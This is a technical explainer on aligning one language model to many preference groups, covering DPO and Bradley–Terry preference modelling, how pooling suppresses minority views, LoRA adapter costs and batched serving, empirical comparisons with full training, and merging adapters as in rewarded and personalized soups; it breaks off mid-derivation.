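# Parameter-efficient adaptation for aligning one language model to many preference groups

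## What does it mean to align one model to many preference groups?

Large language models first learn to write from enormous amounts of text. Their developers then train them further so that their answers suit users, a stage researchers call alignment. Much of alignment relies on human judgements. People compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. The usual method pools everyone's judgements and fits one model to the pool. This works well when people broadly agree, but they often disagree about politics, religion, child-rearing or how blunt an answer should be, and training then has to resolve those disagreements within a single model.

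Aligning one model to many preference groups means enabling it to answer differently for different groups. A preference group is either a set of people whose judgements the model should follow or a stated balance of objectives, such as a particular weighting of helpfulness against caution. A developer could train a separate model for each group, but parameter-efficient adaptation is cheaper. The developer leaves one shared model, the base model, unchanged and trains a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, for each group or for several groups together.

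Aligning one model to many preference groups is mostly what *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) calls steerable pluralism. A model meets this standard if it faithfully follows a particular perspective once someone specifies it. The paper distinguishes this from Overton pluralism, in which the model's output covers the range of views people hold, and from distributional pluralism, in which each answer appears as often as it does in the population.

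### How preference training works

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard pipeline for aligning a model to human preferences. Developers first fine-tune the model on high-quality examples. The model then writes two answers to each prompt, and a human labeller picks the better one. The two answers and the labeller's choice form a preference pair, the basic unit of data for alignment. The pair includes no score or reason for the choice, and in many datasets no information about the labeller.

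To turn such choices into numbers, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every answer y to a prompt x a hidden reward r(x, y), and makes the chance of preferring one answer depend only on the gap between two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities.

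A reward model is a network that estimates these hidden rewards. It is often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one more layer on top that outputs a single number. Training minimizes −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)) over all the pairs, which pushes each preferred answer's score above the rejected one's. The trained model is useful because it can score answers no human has seen.

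The next step is reinforcement learning, which treats the language model as a policy, written π, that gives each possible answer a probability. Training looks for the policy with the highest average reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the starting policy π_ref. The KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, so a larger β keeps the model closer to π_ref. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). A newer one, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above their average. The "group" in its name refers to these answers, not to a group of people.

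DPO, direct preference optimization, gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of the penalized problem:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, this expresses the reward as β · log(π*/π_ref) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so that extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

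−log σ(β · log[π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)] − β · log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)]).

DPO needs only the preference pairs and the starting model, and is simpler to run than reinforcement learning. But it targets the same optimum under the same Bradley–Terry assumption, so pooling preferences across groups affects a minority the same way under both methods.

### What pooling does to a minority

If 70% of people prefer answer X to a prompt and 30% prefer answer Y, the Bradley–Terry model fits this split exactly with a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. This step loses no information about the split, since anyone who knows the gap can recover the 70/30 split from it.

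The problem arises in the policy. Suppose the starting model is neutral between X and Y, and β is 0.1, which *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) describes as a common default for DPO. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of X by exp(0.85/0.1) ≈ (7/3)^10, making them about 4,780 to 1, so a view that three in ten people hold appears in roughly one answer in 4,800.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that if a share p of raters prefers an answer, its optimal probability is proportional to π_ref · p^(1/β). They say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises p to between the 10th and the 100th power. With no KL penalty, the optimal policy gives only the top-scoring answer, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls preference collapse. A strong lean in the starting model also matters.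 *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that an answer with zero probability before training still has zero probability afterward, however much people like it.

These statements describe the exact optimum, which real training only approximates. There is also a reasonable case for favouring the majority. If people disagree because they made mistakes or hardly cared, sharpening a 70/30 split removes noise. The objection to pooling applies when the 30% sincerely hold a different preference. Slocum and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF, a widely used set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in which raters disagree 37% of the time, and they note that much of this disagreement is probably random error.

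One could instead choose a penalty that preserves the split. With β at 1, the optimal policy gives X 70% of the time and Y 30%. Slocum and colleagues get the same effect more flexibly by separating the part of the penalty that rewards variety from the part that keeps the model near its starting point. This represents the population fairly, but fewer users get the answer they prefer. If the model draws its answer without regard to who is asking, 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of people get their preferred answer, compared with 70% under a policy that always gives X. A model can satisfy everyone only if its answer depends on which group the user belongs to.

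With more than two answers, pooling does not even reliably serve the majority. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem that, given unlimited comparisons and a freely chosen score for every answer, the pooled reward ranks answers by their Borda score, the share of comparisons an answer wins against a randomly drawn rival. Suppose 51% of people rank three answers in the order X, Z, Y and 49% rank them Z, Y, X. X wins 51% of comparisons against each rival, so its Borda score is 51%. Z wins 49% against X and 100% against Y, so its score is 74.5%. Z therefore gets the highest reward, although most people prefer X. Some will welcome this as a preference for compromise, but the classic complaint about the Borda rule is that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

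Pairwise comparisons also don't record how strongly people hold their preferences. Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that if each person supplies a single comparison, the data cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one split evenly into two camps with strong opposing views. A model can also fit people well on average but fit small groups poorly. Imai and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on the PRISM dataset (not the training method of the same name discussed later) and on Community Alignment. PRISM contains preference ratings from over 1,500 people, with profiles of the raters, and Community Alignment is a multilingual collection of value-laden comparisons. On both datasets, the model tended to separate preferred from rejected answers less clearly for education groups with few raters than it did on average.

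Some authors conclude that it is better to improve how preferences are aggregated, and to do so openly, than to give each group its own version of the model. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, argues for a "jury" of personal reward models that rank candidate answers and then vote under a stated rule, so that people can inspect and contest the result. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Collective Constitutional AI took the model's written principles from public deliberation, and the resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions with no loss on standard benchmarks. MaxMin-RLHF keeps a single policy and trains it for whichever group it serves worst. An explicit rule is hard to avoid when one decision applies to everyone, as in moderating a forum or allocating donated organs. There is much less reason to force a single answer when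 each person asks a question and reads the reply alone, and most work on adapters is designed for that situation.

### Three things people mean by "group"

The literature uses "group" for quite different things, and a result about one need not carry over to another.

A preference group is often a set of people who share a label, such as a country, party, age band or online community. The label makes it clear whom the model should follow, and a developer can collect those people's judgements and check the model against them. But a label only partly explains what people prefer. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, observe that raters who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Finer labels help only while each one covers enough people. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend using labels to define and audit a population,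 but warn against assuming that everyone under a label holds the same view.

Labelled groups also need to be tested separately. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case in which two groups of equal size choose option A 80% and 20% of the time, respectively. A model that swaps the two rates still matches the overall figure of 50% but misrepresents both groups.

Other researchers group people who tend to pick the same answers. This can catch differences that demographic categories miss, such as a taste for short replies. Wu and Bodhwani caution that a cluster that predicts choices well may not correspond to any stable value or community. They suggest checking whether it survives when the data is resampled and whether it still predicts choices on new questions. Clustering also requires knowing which choices came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues explain in their paper on calibrated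 rewards that, without rater identities, infinitely many different mixtures of people could have produced the same pooled percentages, so the true groups can't be recovered from them.

In a third body of work the "group" contains no people. It is a chosen balance of objectives, each with its own reward model, and the preference weights λ say how much each objective counts:

r_λ(x, y) = λ₁r₁(x, y) + … + λₘrₘ(x, y), with every λ at least zero and all of them summing to one.

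Weights of λ = (0.7, 0.3) on helpfulness and harmlessness define one such group, and (0.3, 0.7) defines another. Experimenters like this setup because they can create as many groups as they want and score each one exactly, without collecting new human data.

Preference weights can represent a group only if the group's reward equals some weighted sum r_λ of the listed objectives, up to a positive scale factor and a term that depends only on the prompt. Suppose two answers score the same on helpfulness and harmlessness, but only one addresses the reader formally. Every λ gives a tie, so none can represent a community that reliably prefers formal address. If one answer instead beats the other on both objectives, every λ ranks it first because weights cannot be negative, so none can represent a group that prefers the other answer. Freedman encountered a version of this problem with reward functions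 learned from data, and allowed negative weights so that some users could dislike what others liked. Adding objectives helps, but *EpiPersona* (2026) repeats the concern that simplified dimensions may not capture the variety of human preferences, however they are chosen.

A method can also combine these meanings. AMPLe, which *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) reviews, infers a person's weights over several dimensions from that person's comparisons, so the balance of objectives is tied to a real person. Most studies of preference weights don't make this link. They show that a model follows the weights it is given, but not that any actual group holds those weights.

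### What a LoRA adapter adds

Nearly all the designs in this field build on LoRA, low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced as a cheap way to fit a large model to new tasks. A language model consists mostly of big weight matrices. Each one turns a list of numbers into another list by multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every entry of every matrix. LoRA leaves the original matrix W₀ alone and learns a correction to it:

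W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, and the constant α sets the size of the correction. A maps each input to r numbers, B maps those to d numbers, and the model adds the result to W₀'s output. A rank-16 correction can therefore change the matrix's output in at most 16 independent directions. Hu and colleagues start B at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the base model. Training then adjusts only A and B.

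A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. A rank-16 adapter for it needs 16 × 4,096 numbers for A and the same for B, a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the original. Doubling the rank doubles the count, and at rank 2,048 the adapter would be as large as the matrix. The share for a whole model also depends on how many matrices receive an adapter. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention layers, the part of the network that relates words to one another. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) explains that later variants leave the choice to the user, and puts typical adapters at 1–2% of the model.

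Because W₀ never changes, preference groups can share one base model, and switching between groups only requires swapping their adapters. In DPO, the base model with its adapter switched off can also serve as the starting policy π_ref, so training an adapter for a new group requires no second copy of the model.

Hu and colleagues conjectured that the change a model needs for a new task has low rank even when the model is huge, which would explain why so small a correction can be enough. They found that a rank of one or two could suffice for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on tasks such as summarizing conversations and translating questions into database queries. Only experiments on preferences can show whether a change of such low rank can also capture the difference between two groups' tastes.

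### The designs, and two ways to do without them

Researchers have tried several ways of dividing adapters among groups:

- Train one adapter for each group, a specialist, and load it when a member of that group asks something.
- Train specialists separately and merge their weights afterwards, in proportions that match the balance someone wants.
- Train one adapter for every balance at once, with the preference weights λ as part of its input.
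- Keep several adapters as experts and train a router, a small network that decides how much each expert contributes.
- Learn a shared basis, meaning a few directions or reward functions from which each group's version is built with its own weights.
- Train a second network to generate a new adapter from a handful of the group's judgements or from a description of the group.

Adapters are also combined for purposes other than serving different preferences. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) treats combining several LoRA plug-ins as its own category of methods, meant to help a model generalize across tasks. Preferences add direct conflict, since two groups can want opposite answers to the same prompt. Training a separate specialist for each group keeps them apart, but each group then has to supply all of its own data. Sharing parameters lets groups learn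 from one another but risks interference, in which training for one group changes the shared parameters and makes the model worse for another.

The simplest alternative is for the developer or user to describe the group in the prompt, without training the model. This requires almost no resources and takes effect immediately, but the model then relies on whatever associations with the description it learned from its training text. Wu and Bodhwani regard a bare label as weak evidence of what a group's members think, and warn that it can produce an exaggerated stereotype. A change in the answers proves little by itself, so they propose measuring how far the model's answers are from the group's actual answers, with and without the description, and checking that the description reduces the distance. They would also include questions on which groups barely differ, to check whether the model caricatures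 a group by exaggerating the difference. Examples of the group's real judgements work better in a prompt than a label does, but they make every request longer.

The other extreme is to train a full model for each group. The paper on calibrated rewards proposes a moderate version of this, with a separately fine-tuned model for each of a few reward functions. It keeps the number small partly because the system must store and query every model. Full training can change every weight, whereas a rank-16 adapter can change each matrix in only 16 directions. A fully trained model is therefore the natural baseline for parameter-efficient designs, at least for a group with enough data to train one.

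## Can a small adapter replace a separately trained model?

The simplest way to serve several preference groups with adapters is to train a separate adapter for each group, using only that group's data. This is also the design closest to training a full model for each group, so comparing the two shows how much a developer saves by training fewer parameters and whether doing so makes the answers worse.

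### The cost of serving 20 groups

Suppose there are 20 groups and the base model has 8 billion parameters. In 16-bit precision each parameter takes two bytes, so a full copy takes 16 GB and 20 copies take 320 GB.

The size of an adapter depends on its rank and on which matrices it changes. A rank-r LoRA adapter adds r parameters for each row and each column of a matrix. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers with seven large matrices in each, and the seven matrices in a layer have 81,920 rows and columns in total. A rank-16 adapter on all of them has 16 × 81,920 × 32 ≈ 42 million parameters and takes 84 MB. Twenty such adapters take 1.7 GB, or about 18 GB with one copy of the base model, which is about an eighteenth of the space twenty full copies take.

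The storage gap widens with more groups, since each new group needs an 84 MB adapter instead of a 16 GB model. It narrows at higher ranks because the adapters are larger. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman et al., September 2025) gives 0.70 billion parameters for a rank-256 adapter on the same model. Twenty adapters of that size, plus the base model, would take about 44 GB.

*LARA* (Ekin, Choi and Jie, 2026) reports a similar saving on a smaller scale. Seven small adapters on one model with 1.5 billion parameters added 33 MB, and the whole system took 3.12 GB of memory, against 21.6 GB for seven copies of the model.

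Training needs memory beyond what the weights take up. For every parameter it changes, the computer has to store a gradient, which indicates how to adjust that parameter, and the running averages that the optimizer uses to set the size of each step. Li and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of 16 GB of memory per billion parameters, or about 128 GB for full training of an 8-billion-parameter model, which is more than a single 80 GB graphics processor (GPU) can hold. With LoRA, the frozen weights take 16 GB, and a rank-16 adapter adds only 0.7 GB at the same 16 bytes per trained parameter.

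Training also stores intermediate results for the text it is processing, so actual memory use is somewhat higher. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) trained rank-32 adapters on Llama-3.1-8B with DPO and variants of it. The runs peaked at 21.5 GB of memory and took seven to nine hours on one shared GPU, for 1,000 steps of 32 preference pairs each.

A developer can train the 20 adapters one after another on the same machine, so training time grows with the number of groups but memory use doesn't. At the pace Ferrara and colleagues report, 20 groups would take 140 to 180 hours.

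LoRA saves much less computation than memory. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines experiments, puts LoRA's compute at about 67% of that for full training. A training step has three parts of roughly equal compute: running the text through the model, passing the error back through its layers, and working out how each weight should change. LoRA still does the first two for the whole base model but skips nearly all of the third. Training 20 adapters therefore takes about as much computation as 13 full training runs.

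| | 20 fully trained models | One base model and 20 rank-16 adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 320 GB | about 18 GB |
| Storage for one more group | 16 GB | 84 MB |
| Training memory, before intermediate results | about 128 GB | about 17 GB |
| Total computation, in full training runs | 20 | about 13 |
| Separate training runs | 20 | 20 |
| Separate sets of preference data | 20 | 20 |

The data may well be the most expensive item. If each of 20 groups needs 10,000 preference pairs, the developer must collect 200,000 human comparisons whether it trains adapters or separate models, and a small group may not be able to supply its share. LoRA could help such a group a little. Li and colleagues note that LoRA sometimes beats full training when the fully trained model overfits, or memorizes its examples instead of learning general patterns. But each group's adapter still learns nothing from the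 other groups' data.

### Answering several groups in one batch

The storage savings would matter less if the server had to handle each group's requests separately. A GPU is most efficient when it processes many requests in a batch, because much of the time spent generating text goes into reading the model's weights from memory, and one read can serve the whole batch. With 20 separate models, each batch can only contain requests from one group, so small groups leave much of the hardware idle.

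Adapters allow mixed batches because LoRA's correction is a separate term. For a request from group g, with input x, an adapted layer computes

W₀x + (α/r)B_g(A_g x).

The first term uses the same weights for everyone, so the server computes it for the whole batch in one large multiplication. The second term uses the group's own two thin matrices. The server sorts the requests by adapter, runs the small multiplications in parallel, and adds each result to the matching request's output. It repeats this at every layer that has an adapter.

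Thinking Machines credits this kind of serving to Punica, a 2023 research system, and reports that the serving programs vLLM and SGLang now offer it too. S-LoRA, another such system, keeps its adapters in the computer's main memory and copies them to the GPU when requests need them, so it can serve more groups than the GPU could hold adapters for at once.

A rank-16 adapter adds about 42 million multiplications per token (a word or piece of a word) to the base model's roughly 8 billion, an increase of 0.5%. Memory reads can increase more. If one batch contains requests from all 20 groups, the server reads 1.7 GB of adapters on top of the 16 GB base model at each step, about 10% more. With 20 full models, it would read 320 GB. The actual slowdown also depends on the software, because GPUs handle many small multiplications less efficiently than one big one.

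Li and colleagues point out that LoRA adds no overhead when the model runs if the developer first adds (α/r)BA to the base weights. But the merged weights suit only one group, so the server can no longer batch that group's requests with other groups' requests. Merging makes sense for a group with enough traffic to keep its own server busy.

When every conversation begins with the same long instructions, servers often save the intermediate results of processing them and reuse those results across users. An adapter changes the results, so each group needs its own saved copy even if the instructions are identical.

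### Does LoRA match full training on preferences?

*A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) was an early large study of adapters for preference training, with more than 300 experiments on four models from the LLaMA and Mistral families. It used LoRA and QLoRA, a variant that compresses the frozen base model to save memory. The study compared adapters only with each other, so its results don't show what full training would have added.

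The results do give a reason to train a separate adapter for each objective. The "groups" in this study are two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers trained adapters on each one alone and on a mixture of both. The instruction-tuned Mistral model started at 1.27 on a test of toxic outputs, where a higher score is better. DPO on harmlessness raised the score to 3.52 and DPO on helpfulness raised it to 2.17, but DPO on the mixture lowered it to −0.03. The researchers suspect that similar prompts in the mixture had conflicting preferred answers.

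This looks like interference, though the training set-up may explain part of it. The standard run lasted 700 steps. If training on the mixture took the same number, it included only about half as many examples of each objective as the specialists' training did. The learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the weights, was also ten times what Ferrara and colleagues later used for adapters on a Mistral model of the same size. Such large changes may have made conflicts between the objectives more damaging.

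The Thinking Machines experiments are a much better test of LoRA itself. Schulman and colleagues varied the rank from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, and searched for the best learning rate separately for each setting. The separate searches were important because LoRA worked best at about ten times the learning rate that was best for full training. Anyone who uses one rate for both will probably undertrain the adapter and then attribute the poor results to its small size.

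Thinking Machines first trained on example answers, using one dataset for following instructions and another for reasoning. High-rank adapters learned about as quickly as the full model. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first, then fell behind at a point that depended on their rank. The team thinks an adapter can hold only a limited amount of information and learns more slowly once the data exceeds that capacity.

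In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2025) studied LoRA on much larger datasets, up to about 20 billion tokens, in programming and mathematics. Thinking Machines cites this work to support the point that LoRA does worse than full training when the data greatly exceeds what the adapter can store. Few preference groups will supply that much data.

Schulman and colleagues found that a rank-1 adapter was enough to match full training in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers. They had expected reinforcement learning to need very little capacity, because each attempted answer gives the model roughly one bit of information: whether it was right. About 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each supply around 320,000 bits, while even a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters.

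None of these experiments used preference pairs, but the argument about information partly applies to them. A preference pair records which of two answers someone chose, which is at most one bit. A group that supplies 10,000 pairs therefore gives at most 10,000 bits about its choices, and a rank-16 adapter has 42 million parameters to store them in. The adapter probably has enough room for the information in the group's judgements, but it may still learn the wrong things from them. DPO also changes the probability of the particular texts in each pair, so the adapter can pick up wording and style unrelated to the choice.

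LoRA can fall short even at a high rank if the developer adapts only the attention layers, as Hu and colleagues did. Thinking Machines got far better results by adapting the MLP layers, which process each token's representation separately. A rank-256 adapter on attention alone did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the MLP layers, although both had about 250 million parameters. Large training batches can also make LoRA perform worse. On a set of 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA's performance dropped more than full training's as the batch grew, and a higher rank didn't fix this. Both methods did best with small batches, so this problem is usually easy to avoid.

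Ferrara and colleagues compare the two directly on preference pairs. Their paper is about removing raters' biases from DPO. To find out whether they could use LoRA for their larger models, they first tested it on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. They signed many of the answers in the training data with invented names and simulated 60 raters who on average favoured names associated with women and with Black people. They then measured how strongly DPO passed this preference on to the model.

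Before DPO, the model put a probability of 0.50 on names associated with women. Full training raised this to 0.964, and a rank-32 LoRA adapter trained at ten times the learning rate raised it to 0.952. The two trained models had also moved almost equally far from the starting model, with a KL divergence per token of 0.037 for full training and 0.038 for the adapter. A separate reward model gave their answers similar scores.

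At forty times the full-training rate, the second adapter's probability rose to 0.996. That is odds of about 249 to 1, compared with 27 to 1 for full training and 20 to 1 for the first adapter. With a badly chosen learning rate, an adapter can therefore push a group's preference much further than full training would. Ferrara and colleagues recommend repeating the check against full training on any new model.

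This is encouraging for LoRA, but it comes from one run per setting on a very small model. Choosing a name for a signature is also an easy preference to learn. A community's views on how to discuss religion or discipline a child affect the whole answer and could need a more complicated change to the model. Ferrara and colleagues used only LoRA at 7 and 8 billion parameters, so they could not compare it with full training at that size.

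Ekin and colleagues tested whether an adapter has to change the weight matrices. Their method, LARA, leaves the matrices unchanged and adds a low-rank correction to the signal passed from one layer to the next. They trained LARA (2.39 million parameters) and a rank-16 LoRA adapter (2.18 million) with DPO on UltraFeedback, a large collection of answers scored by GPT-4. On new pairs of answers, the base model favoured the preferred answer 55% of the time, LoRA 61.3% and LARA 62.5%.

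The difference between the two adapters is too small to support a strong conclusion, and LoRA had the lower DPO loss, at 0.67 against LARA's 0.76. A model unchanged from its starting point has a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so on that measure LARA's confident mistakes outweighed its gains. LoRA could probably have done better too, since Ekin and colleagues applied it to only two of the attention matrices. The form of a small adapter may not matter much, but neither form was compared with a fully trained model.

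A well-tuned adapter should come close to full training for most groups, mainly because each group's preference data is small relative to the adapter's capacity. This is partly an inference, since none of these researchers compared the two methods on human judgements from distinct groups.

### What an adapter learns from one group's data

Even an adapter that matches full training might not learn what the group thinks. OpinionGPT, by Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik, was an early attempt to capture groups' views in adapters. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) describes it as a set of eleven LoRA adapters on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The groups are defined by geography, politics, gender or age, and users choose which group's perspective to hear.

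OpinionGPT reports that LoRA adapters captured the groups' biases more precisely than full training of a smaller model. The comparison changes both model size and training method, so it can't show that LoRA is better. It does suggest that running a larger base model is a sensible use of the memory adapters save.

Czolgowski and Iyasele's own study, from September 2026, shows that an apparent success can be misleading. They used the World Values Survey to define 63 groups of people by country, sex, age and education, and asked models to answer as a member of each group. The test question was how important God is in the person's life, from 1 to 10. For each group they measured the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the real ones. This is the average number of points the answers would have to move for the two distributions to match, divided here by nine, the largest possible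 distance.

They then trained a rank-16 adapter on the five groups that each model represented worst. The training examples were other survey questions, none about religion, with the group's most common answer as the target. This is ordinary training on example answers, without preference pairs. It needed about 1,000 examples and took less than 15 minutes.

For Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, all five groups were American. The distance fell for each group, by 16.8% on average. In one group, men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37% had answered 10, while the original model answered 5 in 90% of its replies. Training reduced the distance for this group from 0.365 to 0.289, or from about 3.3 points to 2.6.

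Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that the adapter learned something about these Americans that carried over to a new topic. However, the results for other groups suggest that much of what it learned may simply have been to give higher numbers. When the adapted model answered as Chinese people, most of whom say that God matters little to them, its answers also rose, and the average distance grew by 50.2%. Answers for Slovaks, who are nearly as religious as Americans, became 10.4% more accurate.

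A developer could spare Chinese users this damage by loading each adapter only for its own group. But it would still be wrong to call this an adapter for Americans, because among the 12 American groups that Czolgowski and Iyasele left out of training, results improved for six and got worse for six.

The same procedure failed on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter Chinese model. The five groups it represented worst were all Chinese men, whom it portrayed as far too religious. After training on their answers to other questions, the model portrayed them as even more religious, and the average distance for these groups grew by 13.9%. Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect the model's smaller size and its earlier alignment training, but say they can't separate these from other causes. They also adapted only two attention matrices in each layer, a placement that Thinking Machines found to be weak. Because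 they tested only one question, it's unclear whether either result would hold for politics or family life.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, used preference training on real people's judgements. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person scored five answers to prompts about gender from 1 to 5 on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings.

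Ratings varied with the raters' backgrounds. In a regression that accounted for country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity together, men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Black raters rated answers as 44% more emotionally aware than White raters did, and conservatives also rated emotional awareness higher than liberals did.

Ali and colleagues used LoRA and DPO to train separate models on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black people. Each group supplied the same number of ratings, and the team repeated the experiment on seven base models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Training on ratings from liberals rather than conservatives improved results on emotional awareness by 5.0 percentage points, and training on ratings from White rather than Black people improved them by 4.7 points. Training on ratings from women rather than men improved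 results on toxicity by 3.4 points.

The adapters picked up modest differences between groups. However, "improvement" here means that the model's answers scored as less toxic or more emotionally aware, not that the model served liberals better than the other model served conservatives. A group that gives higher ratings may still rank the answers in much the same order as everyone else, leaving its adapter little distinctive to learn. A more useful test would check whether the conservative adapter predicts new judgements by conservatives better than the liberal adapter does, and whether the liberal adapter is better at predicting those by liberals.

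Choices unrelated to who the raters were also had large effects. Keeping every rating, including conflicting ones, reduced toxicity by about 53% more than training on the majority vote. A five-point scale reduced it by about 22% more than a yes-or-no scale. These relative figures aren't directly comparable with the percentage-point gaps between groups, but they mean that a developer who collects data differently for two groups could easily mistake the effect of the method for a difference in values.

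Raters within each group also often disagreed. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Alpha was 0.33 among conservatives, 0.39 among liberals and at most 0.44 in all six groups. A specialist for conservatives therefore still pools the judgements of people who often disagree, and can fail a minority of them, as a single shared model can.

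## Can separately trained adapters be merged?

Suppose a developer has trained one adapter for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and a user wants mostly helpful answers with a little extra caution. Neither adapter fits, and training a new one for every balance people might want is impractical. Merging averages the weights of the existing adapters, in the proportions the user wants, to produce a model in between.

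### One training run for each objective

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed this for models trained on several rewards, so a "group" here is a balance of objectives. Every specialist starts from the same model and trains on one reward. If two specialists have weights θ₁ and θ₂, and the user's preference weights are λ and 1 − λ, the merged model is

θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂.

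A merged model is no larger or slower than a single specialist. Merging covers every balance of two objectives with two training runs, whereas training a separate model for each balance in steps of 0.1 would take 11. With three objectives, merging takes three runs, compared with 66 for separate training at the same step size.

Averaging the weights of networks trained from scratch generally fails. The weights of fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model tend to stay close together, and when they do, averaging them has nearly the same effect as averaging the models' predictions.

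Rame and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, using LoRA and PPO. For summaries, one reward model focused on completeness and the other on factual accuracy. The merged models traced almost the same trade-off curve as models trained separately for each balance of the two rewards. They measured the area between each curve and an ideal point, so smaller is better. On news articles, the area was 0.367 for merging and 0.340 for separate training. On Reddit posts, it was 1.176 for merging and 1.186 for separate training. The scores come from the reward models used in training, so they don't measure whether readers would like the summaries.

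Merging worked less well when the rewards were less similar. In an image-captioning test, separate training beat merging when one of the two rewards was a metric that conflicted with the others. Rame and colleagues expect even worse results with fully opposed rewards, because the specialists end up further apart. This seriously limits merging for preference groups, since the groups that disagree most also most need separate treatment.

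### The personalized soups experiment

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, used the same averaging to combine preferences that a user states. They chose six preferences in three opposed pairs:

- an answer that a primary-school pupil could follow, or one that only a PhD student in the field could
- a concise answer, or one with full background
- a friendly and funny answer, or an unfriendly one

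A simulated user picks one preference from each of three pairs, which gives eight combinations. Jang and colleagues used PPO to train a LoRA adapter for each of the six preferences on Tulu-7B, an instruction-tuned LLaMA model. GPT-4 supplied the preference judgements on 10,000 prompts. To serve a user, they merged the three adapters that matched the user's choices. Six training runs therefore covered all eight combinations. With ten pairs, 20 runs would cover 1,024 combinations.

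They compared the merged models with five alternatives on 50 prompts. GPT-4 and 24 crowdworkers judged each pair of answers on the user's three preferences separately, and the answer that did better overall won. The win rates exclude ties.

| Alternative | Merged model's win rate, GPT-4 judging | Merged model's win rate, people judging |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, with no preferences given | 59.9% | 60.6% |
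| Ordinary training on general preferences | 54.9% | 55.0% |
| Original model, with the preferences in the prompt | 55.0% | 62.5% |
| Multi-task training on example answers | 53.4% | 54.6% |
| One model trained by reinforcement learning on all eight combinations | 53.0% | 43.8% |

The evidence that merged models beat prompting is fairly convincing, because human judges preferred the merged models by a wider margin than GPT-4 did. The evidence that they beat multi-task training is much weaker, and the 53.4% win rate could easily be chance. Fifty prompts and eight combinations give at most 400 comparisons, so the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points even if every comparison is independent. Jang and colleagues also used the same 50 prompts to choose which saved version of each trained model to test, which may have inflated the trained models' results against prompting.

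Human judges preferred the jointly trained model to the merged one, but GPT-4 disagreed. People may have preferred the jointly trained model partly because averaging three adapters with equal weights applies each one's change to the base model at only a third of its strength.

Jang and colleagues then added two more styles, sassy and sarcastic, making 16 combinations. Merging needed two new training runs, while the joint model had to be retrained on all 16 combinations. With GPT-4 as the judge, the merged models won 59.1% of the new comparisons.

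The experiment never merges the two sides of a pair, such as friendly and unfriendly. It shows that adapters for different qualities can work together, which is easier than finding a compromise between adapters trained for opposite preferences.

### When averaging gives the best compromise

Rame and colleagues worked out when averaging should succeed. Suppose each reward is highest at its own specialist and falls off with the square of the distance from it, at the same rate η in every direction:

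R₁(θ) = c₁ − η‖θ − θ₁‖² and R₂(θ) = c₂ − η‖θ − θ₂‖².

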